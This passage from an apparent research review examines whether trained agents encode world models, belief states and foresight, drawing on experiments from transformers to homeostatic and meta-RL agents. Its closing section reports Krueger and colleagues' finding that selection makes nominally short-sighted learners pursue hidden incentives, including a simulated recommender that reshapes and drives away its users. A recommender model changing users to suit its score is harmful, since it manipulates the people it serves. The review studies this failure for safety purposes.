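Richens and colleagues state the main limit of their proof, which is that it shows the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses that model, for instance to plan.

An agent could store its answers to the ten-attempt goals in a list, with B for every $k$ from 0 to 7 and A from 8 to 10. An observer could recover the probability 0.8 from where the list changes, but nothing in the agent calculates that number or looks it up. Another agent might estimate the probability and work out the odds afresh each time. Both agents have the same policy, and the theorem depends only on the policy, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

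An agent that handled every possible goal would seem to need something shared, such as a model, from which to compute its answers. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no list of answers would be long enough. The proof, however, needs only a small fraction of those goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. At 50 goals for each combination, a list of 100,000 first moves would be enough, together with a rule for getting back to each state, and that is little for a neural network to store. Because the proof needs so few goals, the theorem applies to more agents, but this also weakens the case that those agents must consult a model.

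Experiments could distinguish an agent that consults a shared model from one that relies on a list of choices. Suppose a radiator weakens, and further training corrects the agent's choices on one type of goal that involves it. An agent with a shared model should then also choose differently on the other goals that involve the radiator, while an agent with a list would change only the choices that training corrected.

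Researchers could also intervene on the activations that seem to encode the agent's world model. Richens and colleagues warn of circular reasoning here, because requiring behaviour to adapt consistently to such an intervention already assumes that the agent has a causal world model. The warning seems fair when researchers assume this consistency, but less so when they test for it.

The recovered probabilities describe what each action would change, which is the kind of information that consequence modelling uses on the four-level scale. But the fact that an agent's policy implies these probabilities doesn't show that the agent projects forward.

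### What a next-token predictor has to keep

Sequence predictors raise a similar question, although they take no actions. Language models, for example, learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). Their basic training rewards them for assigning a high probability to the token that actually comes next, but not for predicting later tokens.

A *belief state* is a summary of the past that is sufficient to predict the whole future as well as the full past would. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) define it in *The Belief State Transformer* as a vector from which some procedure can generate continuations of the sequence with the right probabilities. Many sequences come from a *hidden Markov process*, which moves between states that an observer can't see and emits a token at each move. For these sequences, the probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far, form a belief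 state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process small enough to work through by hand. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each of the three positions a probability of one third.

Suppose the observer sees 0 and then 1. The 0 was either the fixed 0 or a random bit that came up 0. If it had been the random bit, a fixed 0 would have followed, but the observer saw a 1. So the 0 and the 1 were both fixed, and the next bit will be random.

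Now suppose the observer sees 1 and then 0. If the 1 was fixed, the 0 was a random bit and a fixed 0 is due. If the 1 was random, the 0 was fixed and a fixed 1 is due. These two cases are equally likely, because the first 1 is twice as likely to have been fixed as random, but a 0 follows a fixed 1 only half the time and always follows a random 1.

| Tokens so far | What is due next | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
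|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | the random bit | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | fixed 0 or fixed 1, equally likely | 50% | 25% |

The two histories give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the one after. Next-token training still rewards a predictor for distinguishing them, because the later token will eventually be the next one. If the next token is 0, the histories become 0, 1, 0, which is certain to be followed by 0, and 1, 0, 0, which is certain to be followed by 1. A predictor that had merged the two histories could only guess, and would incur one bit of loss on a perfectly predictable token.

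This argument has been proven for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry only an internal state forward. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem by Shalizi and Crutchfield, which implies that such a network can predict each next token as well as possible only if its state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the whole future.

A predictor that distinguishes the two histories is anticipating, but it isn't projecting forward at that moment, because its output is 50–50 in both cases and would be the same without the distinction. It stores the information until a later token makes it useful.

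### Belief states in small transformers

Most language models are *transformers*, which work differently from recurrent networks. A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each position in the sequence. Each layer adds to these vectors and can read from earlier positions. The running total at a position is called its *residual stream*. An *output head* turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

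Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and 64 activations per position, to predict the next token of two hidden Markov processes. They calculated the correct belief state for every input and then looked for a linear map from the activations to those belief states.

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. The linear map recovered this fractal from the last layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training and held up when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle. However, the result is little evidence that the network represents anything about tokens beyond the next one. In Mess3, differences between belief states closely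 track differences in next-token odds, so a network that held only those odds would produce much the same picture.

The second process is the better test because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token odds. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. No single layer, including the last, contained a faithful copy of the belief states, but the activations of all layers joined together did. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances closely ($R^2=0.95$) and the distances between next-token odds only loosely ($R^2=0.31$). Joining the layers makes a good fit easier because it gives the linear map more numbers to work with, but the fit also improved as the network's predictions improved, which suggests that training contributed to it.

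So these networks kept distinctions that they didn't need to predict the next token. It is less clear whether they used those distinctions, since the researchers didn't intervene on the activations or test for a mechanism that updates beliefs. The processes were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token, while a language model may have more than 50,000. For text or even a board game, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold only a compressed version.

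### A theorem on the other side

Hu and colleagues prove that a perfect next-token predictor need not form belief states. Their counterexample has two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second token is always C, so they construct a predictor whose final vector is the same after A as after B. That vector isn't a belief state, because it leaves out how the sequence will end. The predictor still gets the last token right because it rereads the whole sequence so far at every step and produces different vectors for AC and BC.

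Training a network to predict several later tokens doesn't guarantee belief states either. If the sequences are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, each of the two tokens after D or S is equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts each of these tokens separately can treat D and S alike, even though the two letters match after D but differ after S.

This result and that of Shai and colleagues mostly concern different places in the network, so they conflict less than they appear to. The theorem concerns the vector that the output head receives, which only has to yield the next-token probabilities and can drop everything else. The last layer is also where Shai and colleagues failed to find the belief states of their second process. Hu and colleagues describe the earlier finding as a "non-compact" representation, meaning one spread through the residual stream.

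The theorem also concerns what some perfect predictor could do, while the experiments show what training produced. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves their second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the linear representation they found came from training and isn't required for perfect prediction.

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. A recurrent network that merged A and B after the first token of ACA or BCB would have lost the information needed to predict the last token, but a transformer can retrieve it later. Shai and colleagues concede that the theory's implication for transformers is "much less obvious", and hypothesise that the belief state must be somewhere in the layers at each position. A slightly longer home-made example suggests that this isn't strictly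 necessary. With ACCA and BCCB, the layers at the second position only have to predict another C, and they never need to contain the first token because the third position can read it directly. How much a large language model stores in advance, and how much it retrieves when needed, therefore has to be measured.

All these arguments assume a predictor that is as good as possible, and training may not produce one. Hu and colleagues tested this with a puzzle by Bachmann and Nagarajan called the *star graph*, in which several paths lead outward from a central node. The network receives a list of all the connections, along with the centre and the end node of one path, and has to write out that path node by node. Only the first step is hard, because the network has to work out which path leads to that end node. After that, each node has only one way onward.

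Ordinary next-token transformers learned to follow the connections but picked the first step at random, so with five paths they succeeded at most a fifth of the time. In the smallest version of the puzzle, probes of the transformers' activations found only incomplete information about the later nodes. The failure seems to arise because the network always sees the correct path so far during training. It soon gets every later step right by following connections, which leaves only the first step to learn from. Hu and colleagues prove that learning this step alone is at least as hard as learning whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, which gradient-based training is known to struggle with.

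Here, looking ahead would have improved the very next prediction, but training still didn't produce that behaviour. Hu and colleagues' own transformer solved all the versions they tried, but its training explicitly required it to predict the token just before a given later stretch of the sequence, as well as the next token.

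## Training experiments: prediction learned from reward alone

Ordinary training didn't teach the star-graph transformers to look ahead, even though that would have improved their next prediction. Some agents trained on reward have done better. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) ran the most direct test in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*. They gave an agent a network that could learn to predict and made the agent depend on the network's output, but never scored the network on its predictions. They were motivated by the fact that a brain's model of the world arose as a by-product of selection for survival, without evolution training it on prediction errors.

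### Balancing a pole with a wrong model

The main test bed is the *cart-pole*, a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The controller can only push the cart left or right. In the easy version, the pole starts nearly upright and the controller has to keep it there.

Freeman and colleagues show that even a badly wrong model is good enough for this. Near the upright position, and in simplified units, the pole's angle $\theta$ from the vertical obeys

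$$\ddot\theta = c\,\theta + u,$$

where $c$ measures how strongly gravity tips the pole over and $u$ is the effect of the push. A controller that uses $u = -k_1\theta - k_2\dot\theta$ returns the pole to the vertical whenever $k_1$ is larger than $c$ and $k_2$ is positive. Suppose $c$ is really 10, but an engineer believes that it is 15 and chooses $k_1 = 20$ to be safe. The pole stays up anyway.

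The paper goes further and draws all the model's coefficients at random. It then derives a push rule that balances the imaginary pole and applies the same rule to the real one. This works often enough for a random search to find a good controller quickly, even though the model's forecasts are useless and it contains no sensible estimate of the pole's length or the cart's mass. Success at balancing is therefore very weak evidence that a controller has an accurate model.

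In the harder version, called *swing-up*, the controller has to add energy until the pole swings to the top, then remove energy so that it stays there. No linear rule like the one above can do both.

### Observational dropout

To make prediction useful for swing-up, Freeman and colleagues hid the cart and pole from the agent most of the time, a method they call *observational dropout*. The agent has two networks: a policy, which chooses the pushes, and a gap-filling network. Each time step works as follows:

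1. The policy receives an observation and chooses a push.
2. The simulator moves the real cart and pole, and the agent earns a reward that depends on their real state.
3. The gap-filling network takes the observation that the policy has just used, together with the push, and outputs a made-up observation.
4. With probability $p$, the policy's next observation is the real one. Otherwise it is the made-up one.

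The policy receives no indication of whether an observation is real or made up. Between real observations, each made-up observation becomes the input for the next one, so errors build up until a real observation arrives. At $p = 10\%$, the agent gets a real observation every ten steps on average, but about one in eight is followed by at least 20 steps without another.

The two networks learn only from reward. In each generation, the researchers ran 384 slightly different versions of the weights 16 times each, then shifted the weights towards the versions that had earned more. Over 10,000 generations, this comes to about 61 million attempts at the task. Reward shapes the gap-filling network indirectly. If its output puts the pole on the wrong side, the policy pushes the wrong way and the reward falls.

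Agents trained in this way still solved swing-up at $p = 10\%$. At 5%, they solved it about half the time.

This doesn't show that the gap-filling network predicts anything. The two networks together form one large recurrent network, and the made-up observations could be signals that only this policy can use. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and kept their policies small to make it less likely. As a better check, they trained a new policy using the gap-filling network in place of the simulator, then tested it on the real cart. Learning to use such signals would be of little use there, because real observations don't contain them.

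The new policies partly transferred. The more successful ones swung the real pole up and balanced it briefly before it fell, while others kept spinning the pole or drove off the screen. The best gap-filling networks for this purpose came from training at $p$ of roughly 3 to 5%. When real observations were plentiful, the agent could solve the task without a model, and training didn't produce one.

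The models that did emerge were flawed. In one of them, the pole came to rest at a slant, so a policy trained inside it never learned to hold the pole upright. Freeman and colleagues attribute this to the joint training, where errors near the top barely reduced the reward because an occasional real observation was enough to keep the pole balanced. The swing is harder to do without observations, and the network learned to predict that part.

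For comparison, a network of the same size (120 units) was trained explicitly to predict the next observation, using data from an ordinary agent that was learning the task. Policies trained inside the reward-trained model did better on the real cart than policies trained inside this explicit predictor, but the advantage disappeared when the explicit predictor was ten times wider. A plausible explanation is that a small network can't predict everything well, and training on reward makes it use its limited capacity for what the task needs, while a wider network has enough capacity to predict the rest too.

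### How much of this was emergent?

Freeman and colleagues gave the gap-filling network the last observation and the last action as inputs, and used its output in place of the next observation. The training objective had no term for prediction, but a network in that position can do little that is useful except predict. Adding such a module can amount to an explicit directive to predict, so this is a borderline case of emergence without design. The architecture provided a place for a one-step model, and training on reward determined what that model learned.

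Their second task shows how much the network's architecture matters. An agent walks around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding fires, and sees only a 5-by-5 patch around itself. When it steps right, everything in view shifts one column left, so a good predictor mostly has to shift the old view the same way. The researchers compared two gap-filling networks. A *convolutional* network, which applies one small rule at every cell, had 1,201 weights. A fully connected network had 10,650 and could have come closer to the ideal predictor than the convolutional one if the researchers had trained it to predict.

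Under reward alone, the convolutional network did better, presumably because training was more likely to find the right sort of rule. A typical convolutional network reliably predicted the view after moves down and to the right but not after moves up or to the left, which was enough for the task. The fully connected network's outputs didn't resemble predictions at all, yet its agents scored almost as well. So the private code is a real possibility, and we can't tell from an agent's score whether it has one.

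In a third task, a car-racing game, agents could still drive when they missed 70% of the frames. The researchers turned the observations the agents made up for the missing frames back into pictures, which showed the car shifting relative to the road and curves coming up. After a long stretch without real frames, one agent's pictures showed a turn that didn't exist, until a real frame corrected them.

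On the four-level scale, the swing-up agent reaches consequence modelling, because its estimate depends on its own last push and the policy uses that estimate to choose the next one. The network estimates the present rather than the future, filling in what the agent would see if it could look. As in the delayed-control example, the agent has to account for a push whose effect it hasn't yet seen. The transfer test adds evidence, because a new policy tries many pushes that the old one would never have made, and the network's estimates of their effects were good enough to learn from. But neither network compares sequences of pushes before acting, so the experiment gives no evidence of planning.

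### Agents that keep themselves steady

In observational dropout, prediction pays because the researchers hide the world. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, it can pay because of what the agent is rewarded for. The agent has internal variables, such as temperature or water level, and each has a set point. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review this approach, which builds on earlier work by Keramati and Gutkin. They define the agent's *drive* as its distance from the set points. In the simplest case, this is

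$$d(H) = \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the current value of a variable and $h_i^*$ is its set point. The reward is the reduction in drive:

$$r_t = d(H_t) - d(H_{t+1}).$$

Drinking therefore earns a reward when the agent is thirsty and a penalty when it has already had enough.

Adding up the discounted rewards along a path that ends at the set point, and rearranging, gives

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = d(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t d(H_{t+1}).$$

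The agent can't change its starting drive $d(H_0)$, so maximizing reward is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of future deviations. Yoshida and colleagues note that this equivalence requires discounting. At $\gamma = 1$, the formula's last term vanishes, so every route back to the set point earns the same total.

Such an agent may do better by moving away from its set point for a while. Suppose a bell rings one step before a cold blast that lowers body temperature by two degrees, and each step of shivering raises it by one. (These numbers are invented, and the agent can't shiver during the blast itself.) The deviations from the set point are then:

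| Strategy | After the bell | After the blast | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiver at the bell | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the cold | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Shivering at the bell gives a total discounted penalty of $1 + \gamma$, against $2\gamma + \gamma^2$ for waiting, so it is better only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. A short-sighted agent would never shiver at the bell, because the immediate effect is a penalty.

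Keramati and Gutkin simulated a task of this kind in 2014, and Yoshida and colleagues reproduced the result. The simulated animal learned to shiver when it heard the bell, but not at rest without the bell. Its temperature rose before each cold spell, which offset part of the drop.

The shivering is clearly anticipatory, but it may be only a reaction to the bell. The bell is one of the agent's inputs, and the task has only three situations: rest, bell and cold. A Q-table would produce the same shivering without estimating the coming temperature.

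Anticipatory shivering is also the only behaviour of this sort that the review supports with a simulation. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent would sometimes accept a larger error now to end up with a smaller total error, as when the body runs a fever to fight an infection. They illustrate this with a diagram but don't report an agent that learned to do it.

In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues trained a homeostatic agent in a simulated space. It had to find several resources at fixed places while its body used them up and grew tired. After training, its estimate of future discomfort was lowest near whichever resource it lacked, so it had learned where the resources were. But they explicitly trained one of the agent's networks to predict how its state would change, so that predictive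 model was designed. The experiment also didn't test whether the agent acted before a need arose.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use tools such as the *two-step task*, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, to tell habits from model use in animals whose brains they can't easily read. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave a version of the task to a neural network.

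On each trial, the agent chooses action A or action B. Action A leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise. Action B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The more rewarding room is random for each episode of ten trials, while the link between actions and rooms never changes.

The informative trials are those on which an action leads to the unusual room. Suppose the agent chooses B, ends up in room A and gets a reward. A stored habit would strengthen action B, since B came before the reward. An agent that uses a model would switch to A, because room A probably pays and action A usually leads there. In full, the two strategies tend to respond to the last trial like this:

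| Last trial | Stored habit | Model use |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual room, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual room, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual room, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network of 48 units on many such episodes. The network's inputs included its last action and the reward that followed. The researchers then froze the weights, so any learning during a test episode had to happen in the activations. The network's choices followed the model-use pattern. When the researchers removed the reward from its inputs, it performed at chance.

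Model-free training produced behaviour that neuroscientists would conventionally read as model-based, but Wang and colleagues suspected that their network was really a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task's state.

### A counter that looks like a planner

Their suspicion draws on *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), in which Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated several agents on the two-step task. One agent treats the outcome of the last trial as a cue and learns four fixed responses, such as "after a reward in room A, choose A". Another, the "latent-state" agent, keeps a running estimate of which room is currently more rewarding and makes a fixed choice for each possibility. Neither works out where its actions lead before choosing, yet both produce the model-use pattern.

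An even simpler device is enough for the version that Wang and colleagues used. A counter starts at zero in each episode. It goes up by one after a reward in room A or a missing reward in room B, and down by one after a reward in room B or a missing reward in room A. The agent chooses A if the counter is above zero and B if it is below. Each outcome multiplies or divides the odds that room A is the better room by nine, so the counter keeps all the relevant evidence. Both rooms are equally informative, so exploring has no extra value. No agent can expect more reward than this one, although it contains no estimate of where either action leads. Training has already fixed the rule that A is the right choice when room A gives rewards.

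In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) tested whether networks of this kind mainly infer which task they are in. They compared an ordinary recurrent agent with one whose memory they erased after each attempt. From the second attempt on, they gave the agent with the erased memory the identity of its task. The two agents behaved alike and scored about the same, both when choosing between two levers and in a corridor with a goal at one end. Apparently the ordinary agent's memory held little useful information beyond the task's identity.

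Alver and Precup then argue that this explains the model-based behaviour on the two-step task. To infer the task correctly, an agent has to judge how likely its observations are under each possibility, and for that it needs a model of how the environment changes. The general argument is right, but it doesn't quite fit this case. After each trial, the odds that room A is the better one should change by

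$$\frac{P(\text{room} \mid \text{action, A pays})}{P(\text{room} \mid \text{action, B pays})} \times \frac{P(\text{reward} \mid \text{room, A pays})}{P(\text{reward} \mid \text{room, B pays})}.$$

The actions lead to the rooms with the same probabilities whichever room pays, so the left-hand fraction is always 1. The agent needs to know how often each room pays in each case, but for this inference it can ignore where its actions lead. Alver and Precup also didn't test the two-step task itself.

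*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a variant of the task that would make the inference harder. It has transition reversals, in which the two actions swap the rooms they mostly lead to. A reward in room A then no longer indicates which action to choose, so the counter fails. A network could still succeed by inferring which of four situations it is in (two possible rewarding rooms times two possible links between actions and rooms). But it would then be inferring partly what its own actions do, which is much closer to consequence modelling.

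Behaviour does give some information about these mechanisms. The agent that uses the last trial as a cue ignores everything earlier, so researchers can identify it by checking whether older trials affect its choices. The latent-state agent is harder to identify. On a simplified version of the task, its score didn't differ significantly from that of Akam and colleagues' model-based agent, which earned a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for a habit learner. Akam and colleagues could still tell the latent-state and model-based agents apart by fitting each candidate strategy to the choices and comparing the fits. This method works when the true strategy is among the candidates, which nobody can guarantee for a trained network.

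The standard analysis can also misclassify a plain habit learner. A learner that already favours the better action is more likely to choose it, and that action more often leads to a reward in the usual room. The learner then repeats its choice because of its earlier preference, but in the data this looks like a response to the last trial. Akam and colleagues confirm that correcting for the tendency to repeat good choices removes the effect when the reward probabilities alternate in blocks. This artefact probably doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' result, because a habit learner would still have shown a strong tendency to repeat any rewarded choice.

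*Outcome devaluation* is a stronger test than the two-step task. An animal learns to press one lever for one food and another lever for a different food. The experimenter then makes one food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and offers the levers again without delivering any food. An animal that represents what each lever produces will avoid the lever for the devalued food, while a pure habit learner will press both as before. The animal never experienced the change at the levers, so a stored record of which presses were rewarded doesn't help. Lowering the heating controller's target to 17 degrees for the first time would be a similar test.

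### ForageWorld

The two-step task has three states and two actions. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning-like behaviour in a far larger environment called ForageWorld. The agent lives in a 96-by-96-cell arena but sees only the 9-by-11 patch around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, avoid predators, and sleep when tired. Each episode has a new arena.

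The reward is loosely homeostatic. At every step, the agent earns 0.5 if its health, food, drink and energy are all above half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. Unlike the drive-reduction reward, it doesn't depend on how far a variable is from the threshold. It still favours an agent that sets off for food before it is hungry, because a distant cow takes many steps to reach.

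Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained the agent's policy, a recurrent network with 512 units, for three billion steps with a model-free algorithm. Early in training, the agent mostly stayed near its starting point. After about 20,000 training updates, it abruptly began to travel much further. Trained agents explored each new arena in widening loops, then took fairly direct routes back to food patches they had already found. Agents without recurrent memory got stuck in small local loops and died sooner.

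The researchers also examined how agents chose between known patches, using a statistical model of the choices made 50 steps before each meal. Agents preferred patches where they had seen more cows and had been recently, and avoided patches where they had met more predators. These preferences show that the agents remember past events and weigh several of them at once, but stored associations between places and outcomes could lead to the same choices without the agent estimating what will happen at a patch.

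Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations to look for such estimates. The probes could decode the agent's position relative to its starting point, 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, better than chance. This result is the main evidence for the claim that agents without a world model plan far ahead.

However, these agents were not trained on reward alone. At every step, they also had to output their current position relative to the starting point, and they were penalised for errors. When the researchers removed this extra training term, the probes did no better than chance, so reward alone didn't produce the readable positions. The term covered only current positions, so the agents may still have learned something about future positions on their own, but only by building on position tracking that the researchers had trained explicitly.

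Even that is uncertain, because much about an agent's later position can be predicted from its current one. An agent at the edge of the arena can't go further out, so it will probably be nearer the centre in 100 steps. The researchers compared their probes with a baseline built from the average distance travelled per step. A stricter baseline would be a second probe that receives only the current position. If the original probes outperformed it, that would be better evidence that the network encodes where the agent is going. Showing that the agent uses this information would still require an intervention.

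Removing the extra term barely changed the agents' paths, though they did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. An observer who watched only the paths would have had little reason to think that one group carried a readable record of its position and the other didn't.

In all these experiments, behaviour can rule out particular mechanisms, but it can't establish that an agent holds an estimate of a later state or that its action depends on one. For example, a plain habit learner doesn't fit the network's choices in the two-step task, and an agent without memory doesn't forage like the trained ones. Freeman and colleagues got further by taking the gap-filling network out of the agent and testing it separately. In most trained networks, any such model would be mixed in with the rest of the network, so researchers have to find it in the activations before they can test it, as they have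 tried to do with Sokoban agents.

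## Tests of short-sighted learners that act on later consequences

The agents in those training experiments earned reward over many steps, so their objectives favoured preparing for later ones. A short-sighted learner's objective covers only the present step, so it doesn't favour such preparation. For example, if a heating controller were scored only on comfort and electricity use in the current half hour, heating at three o'clock for a frost at five would lower its score. Some developers hope to use short-sighted objectives as a safety measure, since they give a system no incentive to bring about later effects. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a short-sighted objective is enough to keep a learner short-sighted.

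### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. They call such a change in users *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that an algorithm's outputs alter the inputs it later receives. These shifts can be harmless or even welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so changes the data it later receives.

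They describe incentives in terms of three distinctions:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and *absent* otherwise.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

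If some readers are hard to predict, a recommender may have an incentive to drive them away, but that incentive may be hidden from it if it learns from each click separately. A procedure that compares several recommenders after a month could reveal the incentive. Even then, a weak recommender might never learn which articles drive those readers away, so a failure to pursue an incentive doesn't prove that it is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that is revealed to it.

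### The unit test

The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one, which it can't observe.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperation is the better policy when the discount factor is above 1/2. A short-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0, should always defect, because defecting increases the immediate reward by 1/2 whatever happened before. An agent therefore passes this test by defecting and fails if it mostly cooperates.

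The agent's policy is a single adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues first trained it with REINFORCE, a standard model-free algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, and set the discount factor to 0. These agents passed the test and almost never learned to cooperate.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and, after every interval of $T$ steps, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts the settings. Learners were ranked by their reward on the last step of the interval. The reward function and the discount factor stayed the same, yet agents now often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common with larger populations (of 10, 100 and 1,000 tested) and with shorter intervals, which give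 selection more chances to act.

A second test used an ordinary prediction task. The learner has to guess two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the later problem easier. Learners trained by plain gradient descent passed this test too, while those in large populations under selection often gave up accuracy now for the easier problem later.

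### How selection lengthens the horizon

A little algebra shows why the two procedures disagree. If $q$ is the agent's probability of cooperating, its expected reward at any step is

$$q_{\text{last}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_{\text{now}} - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 gives credit only to the present action. The learner cannot change its previous action, so it can gain only by lowering $q_{\text{now}}$, its current probability of cooperating, which moves it towards defection. Population-based training compares whole learners, and a learner's $q$ changes little from one step to the next. Since $q_{\text{last}}$ and $q_{\text{now}}$ are roughly equal, the expected reward is about $\tfrac{1}{2}q - \tfrac{1}{2}$. This rises with $q$, so the same reward moves the population towards cooperation.

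Krueger and colleagues illustrate the selection step with five agents that do not learn themselves. All five have been cooperating, and each earns 0. Agent 1 then switches to defecting. After every step, a copy of the best agent replaces the worst. The researchers work through the first two steps below, and the later rows follow from the same payoffs, with ties broken arbitrarily.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Replacement afterwards |
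|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 (both already defect) |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 (both already cooperate) |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |

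Defection brings a bonus of 1/2 for one step, while the agent still benefits from its earlier cooperation. After that, defection brings a loss and selection removes it. Krueger and colleagues say that the cycle repeats after step 2, but on these payoffs defection seems to die out. In the full experiments, REINFORCE keeps pushing every agent back towards defection, so the result depends on whether REINFORCE or selection is stronger.

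Selection that adds up rewards over a longer period can't explain this example, because its interval is only one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, and they ran a control for each. One control replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Agents then learned to cooperate only when $T$ was greater than 1, so scoring over a longer period is enough to make them fail the test. The other mechanism is the correlation between what an agent does now and what it did one step ago.

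One experiment used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. The agent keeps an average of the reward that followed each action, takes the action with the higher average, and acts at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time, and this persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. When the agent cooperates for long stretches, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0. When it defects several times in a row, only the first defection earns 1/2 and the rest earn −1/2. The averages for the two actions stay close together, at about −0.07, and the average for defection never stays higher for long.

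That failure occurred only when the researchers started the agent in the cooperative state and gave it an artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection. Without this set-up, Q-learning always learned to defect.

The agent does not predict future states in any of these cases. Its policy in the main test is a single number with no input, so it cannot store an estimate of the next state. Its actions bring later benefits because selection kept learners whose past actions had already brought benefits. Its apparent foresight came from training, as with the Q-table that heats at three o'clock. A larger network under the same selection could learn to forecast, but cooperation alone would not be evidence that it had.

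### A simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click, and the service shows that article. Users then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them, and their interest in that type of article grows. The researchers wrote both effects into the simulation, so some shift in the users was certain. They wanted to know whether selection would increase it.

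One experiment trained recommenders in groups of 20, with and without population-based training, and was repeated 20 times. Population-based training selected among the recommenders every ten steps, based only on their accuracy. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the user base and the users' interests changed faster, and those interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

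A more accurate recommender might shift its users more for reasons unrelated to any hidden incentive, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those under selection caused more shift above 60% accuracy but less below it. This comparison is the best evidence that selection favoured recommenders partly for how they changed their users. The result holds only when the mix of users starts out roughly even and the user base changes faster than individual interests do.

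The proposed remedy is *context swapping*. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so each one inherits conditions that another learner created. In the prisoner's dilemma, $q_{\text{last}}$ then belongs to a different agent. Cooperating still lowers the agent's own reward by 1/2, but the benefit goes to the next agent, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Swapping brought cooperation close to the level without selection in both unit tests, and it stopped the Q-learning failures entirely. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

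In the news simulation, context swapping had no noticeable effect on the shift under selection, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies diverge, so a recommender suited to one group of users is moved to a group with different interests. If so, the method is least useful where a system changes its surroundings most. It also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be hard to guarantee for users who talk to one another.

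### Do real feeds shift their users?

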